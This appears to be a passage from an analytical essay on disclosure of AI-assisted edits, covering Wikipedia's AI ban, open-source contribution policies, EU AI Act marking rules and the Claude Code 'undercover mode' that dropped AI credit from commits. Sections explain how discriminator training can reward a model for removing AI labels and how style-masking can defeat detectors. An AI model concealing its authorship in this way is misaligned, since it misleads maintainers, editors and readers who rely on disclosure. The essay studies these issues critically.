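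### Rules that don't depend on who wrote the code

Hora and Robbes found that 88 of the 118 policies (74%) require a person to oversee AI-assisted work and take responsibility for it. In Ghostty, a terminal program, contributors must be able to explain what their changes do without help from AI. A maintainer can check this by asking questions, whether or not the change is labeled. This may reveal that a contributor doesn't understand a patch, however human it looks. But the check could miss someone who privately asks a chatbot for the answers, and it could be unfair to a newcomer whose fix is right but who struggles to explain it in English.

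Size is easier to check. *[RFC] LLVM AI tool policy*, a draft for the compiler project LLVM, included a guideline that new contributors should keep their patches small. A maintainer can apply this guideline without guessing who wrote the code, but it burdens newcomers who have a good reason to make a large change.

Inspection can't settle every question about code, though. In a reply to *[RFC] LLVM AI tool policy*, one participant objected that nobody involved in a pull request can reasonably know whether AI-generated code has licensing problems. A function copied from a project with an incompatible licence may pass every test. With a label, the project would know which changes carry this risk, although the label would not prove or rule out copying.

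### Wikipedia's ban and its exceptions

On 20 March 2026, the volunteer editors of English Wikipedia accepted a new rule that prohibits using large language models to generate or rewrite article content, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*. Adair (2026) reports in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* that more than 40 editors took part in the discussion and overwhelmingly supported the change. The previous rule covered only new articles written from scratch, so it did not apply to AI edits.

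Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models has two exceptions. Editors may ask a model to suggest refinements to their own writing and use some of them after human review, provided the model adds no content of its own. They may also use a model to translate articles from another language's Wikipedia. heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist* explains that translators must know the other language well enough to confirm the translation is correct.

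The first exception covers only an editor's own writing, so it doesn't allow someone to run other people's paragraphs through a chatbot. Editors soon narrowed it further, and by 27 March the text allowed "basic copyedits" instead of "refinements", as quoted in Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026). The new wording probably excludes recasting a dull sentence, which might have counted as a refinement.

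The rule also includes a warning that models can go beyond a request and change a sentence's meaning so that the cited sources no longer support it. The "grammar correction" that reversed a student's reasoning about self-driving cars was an error of this kind. In an encyclopedia, such an error would leave a real citation attached to a false statement.

### Style as a clue but not as proof

Wikipedia's ban depends on where the text came from, which an editor usually can't see. Some people also write like a language model, so the guideline requires more than "stylistic or linguistic signs" to justify sanctions. Under the guideline, editors should consider the person's other recent edits and whether the text complies with the site's core content policies. Repeated misuse can lead to a permanent ban, according to SiliconANGLE's *Wikipedia cracks down on contributors using AI to generate content*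 (2026).

This protection applies only to people. If the sources don't support a paragraph, another editor can still remove it without establishing who or what wrote it. Someone who uses AI and checks every fact may never attract attention, even though the ban covers that use too.

Wikipedia's guide to signs of AI writing lists common clues, such as inflated claims of importance and phrases like "stands as a testament". The guide is advice rather than policy, and it treats the clues as pointers to less visible problems. In one example, a sentence about a restaurant in Adelaide mentioned news coverage "underscoring its role as a well-known late-night venue" and cited a reference that did not exist. Deleting only the inflated phrase would improve the prose but leave the invented reference in place. The guide warns that removing the signs "could just make detection harder". Training a model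 to avoid those phrases could have the same effect across many articles, unless the training also stopped it from inventing references.

Wikipedia keeps earlier versions of its articles, which gives its editors evidence that a teacher with only a finished essay lacks. In *WikiProject AI Cleanup/Guide*, volunteers advise others to find the edit that introduced a suspicious passage before calling it AI-generated. A person almost certainly wrote any passage added before 2023, and the volunteers report that suspicious passages turn out to be that old "startlingly often". The original edit can also contain stronger evidence of AI use that later editors have removed, such as a chatbot's remarks to its user.

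The volunteers also tell editors never to use a detector's score as the only evidence for an accusation. That caution is reasonable, since even trained detectors averaged only 78% accuracy on Wikipedia editing tasks in *WETBench* (Quaremba, Black and colleagues, 2025).

Traces left by a chatbot are better evidence of AI use than suspicious adjectives. Since August 2025, Wikipedia administrators have been able to quickly delete a page that contains a phrase such as "Here is your article about", according to heise online's *Wikipedia responds to AI flood with new rapid deletion policy*. In September 2026, English Wikipedia turned on a tool that warns people when they paste text containing a chatbot's metadata. These measures should rarely affect people who write without AI, but they miss anyone who removes the traces first.

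Requiring better evidence for sanctions doesn't prevent false accusations. In the discussion *Forums that forbid AI content… How's it going?*, a Wikipedia editor with 16 years' experience describes being wrongly accused of adding AI content to an article they had mostly written. They complained to Wikipedia's arbitration committee and to the foundation that runs the site, so far without success. This is only the editor's side, but it shows that an accusation can do harm even when the accused person keeps their account.

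### From one edit to an editor's record

If a person has made 300 edits with AI and each takes ten minutes to verify, another volunteer needs 50 hours to check them all. Wikipedia's guideline on presumptive removal of AI-generated content, from July 2026, lets editors reverse a series of edits without reviewing each one.

The person who made the edits must meet at least one of these conditions:

- administrators have blocked them for AI use
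- they are inactive, with no more than five edits to articles in the past 30 days
- they have disclosed their AI use and agreed to a clean-up
- other editors have agreed on a noticeboard that presumptive removal is appropriate

A blocked person must also have had time to appeal, usually about a week, and must not have an appeal pending. In every case, the edits must match the timing and pattern of other edits that editors have judged very likely to be AI-generated.

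Editors ordinarily check whether a passage is accurate and whether its sources support it. Under presumptive removal, they establish a pattern of AI use once and apply that finding to a whole series of one person's edits. They can then reverse an edit because of who made it and when, even if it contains no typical AI phrases. A human-like style therefore does little to protect an edit once its author has a record of AI use.

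Any editor can restore the removed text, but they must review the content and its sources, correct any problems and take responsibility for the result. If the person who added the text was the only significant contributor to an article, editors can propose deleting the whole page. An uninvolved administrator can delete it after five days if nobody has objected and the conditions are met.

This catches edits that would look harmless alone, but it will also remove some good work. Suppose AI wrote 240 of a person's 300 edits and the person wrote the other 60 unaided during the same weeks. The matching pattern may not separate the two groups, so all 60 could be removed, along with any accurate AI edits. Inactive editors are especially at risk because they may not notice in time to object. Disclosure has a drawback here too, since a person who admits to using AI and agrees to a clean-up allows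 others to reverse their past edits without review.

The harm is at least easier to undo than a ban. Editors should link each removal to a discussion that justifies it and invite others to restore the text. The guideline does little about new accounts, which have no record, or people who use AI only occasionally.

### The exemption for editing in EU law

Article 50 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, has applied since 2 August 2026. Its second paragraph requires companies that provide generative AI to mark the output in a machine-readable form, so that software can identify it as generated or manipulated by AI. Companies whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply, so the duty now covers those systems too.

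The law exempts AI systems when they perform "an assistive function for standard editing" or don't substantially alter a user's text or its meaning. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) define standard editing as preparing existing content for publication without generating new content, for example by making small improvements to grammar or readability. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law with final authority.

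Applied to common tasks, the Commission's definitions and examples give these results:

| What the AI does | Does the output need a mark? |
|---|---|
| Corrects grammar or spelling | No |
| Polishes wording without changing its meaning or style | No |
| Translates a text | No |
| Summarises a text | Yes |
| Rewrites a text, changing its style, structure and meaning | Yes |
| Rewrites a text, changing only its style | Unclear |
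| Fixes a bug in source code | No |

A grammar fix is therefore exempt, and a full rewrite that changes the meaning needs a mark. It is unclear whether a rewrite that changes only the style needs one, because the Commission's definition and its example differ. The definition treats material changes that affect "meaning, style or intent" as more than standard editing, while the example of rewriting that needs a mark changes "style, structure and meaning". If a model kept every event in a personal story but replaced the writer's plain voice, the edit might need a mark under the definition but not under the example. The Commission leaves such cases to individual assessment.

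The amount of changed wording doesn't determine whether an edit needs a mark. A translation replaces nearly every word and is exempt, although the law firm Covington reported that an earlier draft of the guidelines would have required a mark. Changing "defend" to "oppose" in the sentence about the tax replaces only one word, but the output would presumably need a mark if the AI returned the whole sentence. If the AI returned only the replacement word, the output might not need one, because the Commission also excludes very short outputs such as single words.

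The exemption also depends on what the AI did, not on what the user requested. If a user asks a chatbot to fix the grammar, the output is exempt if the chatbot only corrects a comma, but not if it rewrites the argument. Providers would therefore need software to judge whether each edit changed the meaning, which similarity scores do unreliably. A provider could mark all output to be safe, but then a learner's corrected essay would carry the same mark as a complete rewrite, and a teacher might draw the wrong conclusion.

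Readers can't see the mark without a detection tool, which providers must make available. The mark shows that AI generated or altered the text, but not necessarily which words it changed. The Commission does not require providers to keep a full history of changes. A mark stored in a file's metadata may also disappear when someone copies only the words. Providers must make their marks robust, but only as far as is technically feasible.

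The marking duty does not cover source code or comments integral to it, so the main rules for AI patches are still the trailers and policies that open-source projects have adopted.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU AI Act's transparency rules. The Commission published the final version on 10 June 2026, with one part on machine-readable marks and another on visible labels. The Commission and a board of member states' representatives have since judged the code adequate, according to *EU AI Act Update*, a summary by the law firm Stephenson Harwood. Companies that don't sign the code have to show in some other way that they comply. Breaking the rules can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small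 and medium-sized companies.

### When editorial review replaces a label

Article 50 requires visible labels on some texts too. Organisations and professionals who use AI to generate or manipulate text must disclose this if they publish the text to inform the public about matters of public interest, such as politics or health. They don't need a label if someone holds editorial responsibility for publishing the text and either a person has reviewed it or an editor has controlled its content.

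The Commission expects this review to address the substance, with fact-checking as the minimum. A spelling check or quick approval is not enough. If someone uses AI to make substantive changes after the editor signs off, the exemption no longer applies.

Suppose a newspaper columnist's AI tool changes "Only a fool would defend this tax" to "Many economists consider the levy difficult to justify". The tool's provider has to make sure the output carries a machine-readable mark, because the edit adds a claim. But the newspaper can print the sentence without a visible label if an editor has checked whether many economists hold that view and the publisher takes responsibility for the column. Readers could then hold the publisher accountable for the claim, but they would not learn from the page that an AI had written it.

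## Whether human-likeness serves transparency or concealment

Supporters of human-like editing mostly care about how easily people can see what changed, while critics mostly care about whether people can see who or what changed it. Both can be right about the same edit, because an edit can look human whether or not a label says an AI made it.

### Form and disclosure

The table sorts AI edits by form and disclosure. In its example, a columnist has written "Only a fool would defend this tax", and a newspaper editor receives the revised column.

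| Form of the edit | With disclosure | Without disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Human-like | "Only a fool would" becomes "It is hard to", in a tracked change under the AI tool's name | The same tracked change appears under a colleague's name |
| Machine-like | The AI recasts every sentence, and the column carries the note "edited with AI" | The AI recasts every sentence, and the column carries no note |

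In the last case, an editor without an earlier draft has only the style of the prose to go on.

The same edit can also be transparent to one person but not to another. A columnist who asks a chatbot for help knows where the new wording came from. The editor may not know, and the newspaper's readers probably know even less. People who disagree about whether an edit is transparent may simply have different readers in mind.

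Leaving off a label and giving a false name are different kinds of concealment. *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI* (Babel, Saunderson and Rismani, 2026) draws on an earlier distinction between hiding the truth and showing the false. An unlabelled column hides the truth, whereas a colleague's name on an AI's edit shows something false, as Luc Esape's profile picture did on the Repairnator patches.

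Babel and colleagues sort robots and chatbots into four levels, depending on whether they claim to be human-like, to act on their own goals, or to have a self. For most applications, they recommend a level at which a machine may have human-like features but openly says it is a machine. They count even this level as a form of deception, because human-like features can lead people to think a machine has intentions or feelings. The nearest equivalent in editing is a small edit under the tool's name. A corrected comma is unlikely to give that impression, so their concerns apply much more to missing or false labels on edits than to an edit's size or pattern.

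### Making changes easier to inspect

An author who sees that "Only a fool would" has become "It is hard to" can accept or reject that one change and keep the rest of the column, including its voice. Similarly, the three developers who compared repairs for Zhu and colleagues nearly always found the smaller repair easier to review. These benefits are the same whether or not the edit is labeled as AI-generated, so they give no one a reason to hide AI use.

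They matter less to someone who sees only the finished text. A subscriber can't tell whether the column went through three small edits or one rewrite, though they may enjoy it more if the columnist's voice survives. For them, the main effect of human-like editing could be that the column no longer sounds like AI.

Reviewers can also trust small edits more than they should. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 57.7% of respondents said that the size of an AI-authored change affected their trust in it. Reviewers who read short changes less carefully could miss "defend" becoming "oppose", or "<" becoming "<=". But a careful reviewer is still better off with a short change, because they can read every character of a one-line patch, which few people would do with 60 new lines.

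### Harmless help and the cost of admitting it

The case for leaving off a label is that disclosure can make others distrust people more than their use of AI deserves. A student who asks a chatbot to fix a few articles and prepositions may be distrusted as much as one who asks it to write the whole essay. Schilke and Reimann found that people lost trust in someone who admitted to using AI even for proofreading.

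Some programmers make the same case about code. In a Hacker News discussion of Claude Code, one developer said they credited the agent on old projects that it maintained almost alone, but not on small fixes for bugs they had found themselves, if they had checked its work. When someone asked what was wrong with honesty, another developer replied that some maintainers are "hysterical".

A third developer in the discussion thought that people object to AI code for various reasons, and that deliberately deceiving them would be unethical even if all those reasons were bad. This argument is especially strong when a project bans AI code. Aseprite's maintainers refuse it, and a contributor who hides it takes that decision away from them. The argument is weaker when nobody has asked and the help was trivial, since few people would feel deceived to learn that software had corrected a typo.

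Hiding harmless AI help can also hurt people who disclose it. Suppose 80 contributors use AI, 60 of them lightly and 20 heavily. If all of them disclose it, only a quarter of those whose work is labelled are heavy users. If 50 of the light users stop disclosing, 30 contributors still have labelled work, and two thirds of them are heavy users. Reviewers then have more reason to distrust labelled work, including that of the ten light users who still disclose, and more light users may stop disclosing as a result.

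Contributors gain little from hiding AI help when disclosing it would do them little harm. In an experiment by Butler and colleagues, Microsoft engineers barely reacted to a sentence saying that AI had helped. A contributor in a workplace like that could label small edits without much risk.

### Style as a warning

One developer in the Hacker News discussion wants AI code labeled because it "just makes different kinds of mistakes" and so needs a different kind of review. Without a label, an AI's style may be the only sign that a reviewer should look harder, and training a model to edit like a person could remove that sign.

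How much a reviewer would lose if AI edits looked human depends on what their style reveals. Suppose a project receives 100 changes, of which AI wrote 40. Ten of the AI changes and three of the human ones contain a hidden fault, and the maintainers have time to examine 40 changes closely.

- With no labels or clues, they choose 40 at random and examine about five of the 13 faulty changes.
- With accurate labels, they choose the 40 AI changes and examine ten of the faulty ones.
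- With style alone, they might suspect 15 of the AI changes and six of the human ones, and choose the other 19 at random. If the suspicious changes are no worse than others from the same source, they examine about six of the faulty ones.

In this example, using style to choose which changes to examine is only slightly better than using nothing. But the clumsiest AI changes may also be the most carelessly made. If eight of the ten faulty AI changes were among the 15 with an obvious AI style, the maintainers would examine about nine faulty changes, almost as many as with labels.

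So the objection is strongest when style reveals carelessness as well as origin. A contributor who leaves a chatbot's stock comments in a patch may not have read the patch either, so the comments serve as a warning to maintainers. Training that removed the comments but not the faults would leave maintainers worse off, but training that also reduced the faults might not, because maintainers would have fewer faults to catch.

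Style is also an unfair sign of AI use. When one developer wrote that AI code is obvious because nobody comments every method in perfect grammar, another replied that they had written comments that way for years and expected someone to accuse them of being an AI. A contributor who wants to deceive can ask a model to drop the emojis and stock phrases, so suspicion falls mostly on careful human writers and on AI users who haven't tried to hide their use.

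### Rewarding a model for seeming human

A developer may want human-sized edits and still train a model to hide its role in them. The risk is greatest when a discriminator judges the edits, because training is meant to continue until the discriminator can only guess which ones came from people. If the discriminator can see an AI label, training also rewards the model for removing the label.

Suppose a company trains a model on whole commits, including their messages. An AI trailer appears in 1% of the human commits and at first in all of the model's. An ideal discriminator would give a commit with the trailer a score of 0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 1), or about 0.01. If the model leaves the trailer out, the score is close to 1. Training would quickly teach the model to omit the trailer, even though nobody had asked for that.

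The bug-fixing experiment by Damani and colleagues avoided this problem because its discriminator received only the programming problem and the two versions of the program. The classifiers for argument edits don't reward concealment directly either, since an edit would get the same score with or without an AI's name on it. But the training can still aid concealment indirectly, since detectors miss light edits more often than heavy ones.

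A developer can therefore reward human-like form, keep the label out of the training, and have software add it after the model has finished. This is also more reliable than asking the model to add it. Clermont (2026) explains in *Keep Claude Code out of your commit messages for good* that many developers instruct Claude Code not to list itself as a co-author, but it may do so anyway a few hours into a session. A setting in the program removes the credit every time. A project that wants to keep labels could rely on software for the same reason.

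This answers the objection only if the developer wants the label to survive. A company that sells a tool for evading AI detectors would have no reason to add one, and it could use the same training methods.

### "Human" as a stand-in for "good"

People introduce bugs, write clumsy sentences and submit patches that other people reject. In METR's blind review, about a third of the human programmers' patches were rejected, so a model that matched those programmers perfectly would presumably have had the same share rejected.

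Research on chatbots also gives reason to doubt that users want models to seem human, although it concerns tone rather than edits. Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HUMT DUMT*, measured how human a text sounds by using GPT-2, an older language model, to compare two probabilities:

score = log(probability of "he said" or "she said" followed by the text ÷ probability of "it said" followed by the text)

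A text that is three times as probable with a person as the speaker scores the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1. Across more than 400,000 examples, people tended to prefer responses with lower scores. Participants in a smaller study thought pleasantries such as "happy to help" made answers wordier and less informative.

That finding isn't enough to decide how a model should edit. The measure gives computer code a negative score, so a patch would be scored as non-human even if a person had written every line. It also scores a text as a whole, but whether an edit is human-like depends on how the text changed. If an edit corrected one comma in a formal sentence, the edit could be very human-like even though the sentence scored low for its tone.

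A better argument for human examples is that they reflect standards nobody has written down. Zhu and colleagues could reward minimal repairs because they had inserted the bugs and knew the smallest fix. But no one knows in advance how much of a rambling paragraph an editor should cut, or how many lines should move when a programmer reorganises a function. Records of what competent people did may be the best guide, though the developer still has to choose whose edits to copy.

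Trying to make edits look machine-made could also do harm. In *Dehumanizing Machines* (Cheng, Blodgett and colleagues, 2025), 350 people rewrote chatbot responses to seem less human. The researchers combined these rewrites with earlier proposals into a list of ways to make a system's output less human-like. The list has separate entries for removing "I" and for stating outright that the system isn't human.

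In a chatbot's own reply, either change might help users remember that they are talking to software. But the "I" in a student's essay refers to the student, so a model that removed it to make its own involvement obvious would damage the student's voice. Models already cut pronouns when they edit essays. A label makes the AI's involvement clear without changing the text.

### Who answers for the change

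Clermont turns off Claude Code's credit because Clermont reviews all of the code before submitting it and takes full responsibility for it, not out of fear of prejudice. On this view, the name on a commit should identify the person who answers for the change. Several developers in the Hacker News discussion agreed. One asked whether they should also list the coding equivalents of a spell-checker, and another compared the automatic credit to "Sent from my iPhone", which advertises the product.

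This has some merit, because a maintainer with a question about a patch needs a person who can answer it, and naming Claude Code in the project history doesn't provide one. The advertising complaint is also fair, but it is about the wording. A developer who made it suggested a plain warning that AI had generated the code, without naming the product. Others pointed out that a contributor can mention AI use in the pull request instead of the commit.

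The comparison with ordinary tools is weaker. Knowing which model wrote a function might help a reviewer find mistakes, but knowing which text editor someone used wouldn't, because an editor doesn't decide how the function should work. One developer expected records of which model wrote which code to become more useful over time. For example, if a model turned out to have mishandled time zones for several months, a project that kept such records could search its history for that model's commits.

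The same applies to copied code. One person in the discussion advised against documenting uncertain legal risks. Another replied that keeping no record wouldn't give anyone the right to use the code and would make it much harder to find and replace later. The submitter can accept responsibility for copying, but the project may still have to remove the code.

Responsibility also means little if the submitter can't carry it out. Before merging a patch, a maintainer doesn't know how much of it the submitter has read. A label doesn't reveal this either, which is why many of the reviewers surveyed by Rahman and colleagues would ask newcomers to show that they understood the code.

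### The Claude Code dispute

At the end of March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code. A debugging file in a routine update pointed to an archive of nearly 2,000 files and about 500,000 lines, according to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026). Developers copied the code within hours, and those who studied it found an "undercover mode" for Anthropic's own staff.

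The mode applied when employees used Claude Code on public and open-source projects. According to *claude code source code leaked what we found inside* (2026), an analysis on the blog AkitaOnRails, it was meant to stop the AI from accidentally revealing internal information in commits and pull requests. Another analysis, *Claude Code's Undercover Mode*, explains that this information could include the codenames of unreleased models and the names of internal projects. The mode also left out the usual credit to Claude Code. It existed only in internal versions because Anthropic's build process removed it from the version customers received.

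*Inside Claude Code*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, suggests the mode may have let Anthropic test advanced models or work with unannounced partners without revealing it. That is a plausible business reason that doesn't require any wish to fool maintainers about who wrote the code.

Scientific American's *WTF, Anthropic's Claude Code keeps track of every time you swear* emphasised the effect on people outside the company. It described code that removed Anthropic's names, even "Claude Code", so that work in public projects would appear entirely human. It quoted Alex Kim, an independent developer and author of a technical analysis, *The Claude Code Source Leak*. Kim thought it reasonable to hide internal codenames but wrote that "having the AI actively pretend to be human is a different thing". Kim also called the mode a "one-way door", because staff could force it on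 but not off.

The dispute centers on the distinction Kim drew. Anthropic had to keep a codename out of the message to protect it, but it didn't obviously need to leave out every sign that an AI had helped, since "AI-assisted" names no model or project. The best argument for Anthropic is that even a general label might let outsiders pick out which of an employee's commits came from an AI and study them for signs of a new model. But people already knew that Anthropic made a coding agent and could guess that its employees used it, so omitting the label probably added little secrecy.

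Some developers thought critics were making too much of the leak. In the Hacker News discussion, one noted that any user could already switch off the credit and that much of the mode concerned secrets only Anthropic's staff would know. Another thought the company wanted the human contributor, rather than Claude, to take the blame for bad code. Several people found that acceptable, since they would hold the contributor responsible anyway.

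Clermont's setting still differs from the mode for staff in who decides whether to credit the agent. Clermont makes that decision as the person who answers for the code, whereas Anthropic made it for its employees under the mode Kim described. An employee contributing to a project that required disclosure would presumably have had to add a statement by hand, contrary to the tool's default.

Maintainers who saw the mode as a lie about where patches came from reacted most strongly. One free-software developer wrote that their policies required them to ban all of Anthropic's employees and contractors from their projects. The developer argued that any project using a Developer Certificate of Origin should do the same. In that certificate, contributors typically state that they wrote at least part of the code, or received it under a suitable licence, and that they have the right to submit it.

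Maintainers have a good reason to care about AI use, because a contributor who generated a whole patch may not be able to certify that they wrote part of it. But an unlabelled patch doesn't by itself make the certificate false, since an employee could have written half of the code, checked the rest and had every right to submit it. The proposed ban would also affect employees who had never used the mode, and it would do nothing about contributors elsewhere who had turned off the credit for themselves.

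The leaked code shows how Anthropic designed the mode to work, but not how many patches employees submitted with it or whether any of those patches broke a project's rules. Anthropic told Axios that human error in packaging the release caused the leak and that no sensitive customer data was exposed. That statement didn't address the mode, and the company didn't respond to Scientific American's request for comment.

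In the table's terms, the mode moved edits from disclosed to undisclosed without changing their form. The published descriptions concern names and credits, not patch size or code style. Anthropic therefore didn't need human-like edits to conceal an AI's involvement, and a ban on training models to make small changes wouldn't have helped a maintainer who wanted to know about that involvement.

But human-like form could make such a mode more effective. A maintainer who received an unlabelled 60-line rewrite for a one-line bug might have suspected an AI and asked about it, while an unlabelled one-line fix would have raised no questions. The case also involved less concealment than what the Repairnator team did, because Luc Esape didn't exist, whereas a patch from an Anthropic employee came from a real person who could answer for it.

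### What developers promise about AI identity

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published principles for how their models should behave, and these deal with honesty in conversation more directly than with edits. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic wrote that Claude should never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely wants to know whether they are talking to a human, even if a business has given Claude another name and personality. Anthropic also wrote that Claude should not create false impressions through selective framing or technically true statements.

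A maintainer who merges a patch usually hasn't asked whether an AI wrote it, so the rule about denial doesn't apply. The closest provision in the same document is a standard of professional conduct that Claude should not deceive third parties on behalf of the people it works for. A maintainer counts as a third party here. They would infer nothing from a missing label if nobody in the project labels AI work, but if the project requires disclosure, they would normally infer that the contributor didn't use AI. Leaving the label off an AI-written patch would then create a false impression, even if everything the contributor said was true.

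OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, said in its February 2025 version that models should not mislead users, either by lying or by deliberately withholding information that would change their understanding of important facts. It allowed businesses to give a model a persona or keep secret which model they used, if they had a legitimate reason. This duty to users does little for the people who receive an edit. The user who requested the edit already knows that an AI made it, but the teacher, maintainer or reader who receives it may never have used the model.

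None of these provisions requires a label on an edit. They also govern what a model does, and a label can disappear without the model's involvement. Anthropic's mode for staff worked partly by giving Claude instructions, so a rule about Claude's honesty could apply to it. Clermont's setting operates in the software around the model, and a contributor can also delete a trailer by hand. The maintainer receives the same unlabelled patch in all three cases.
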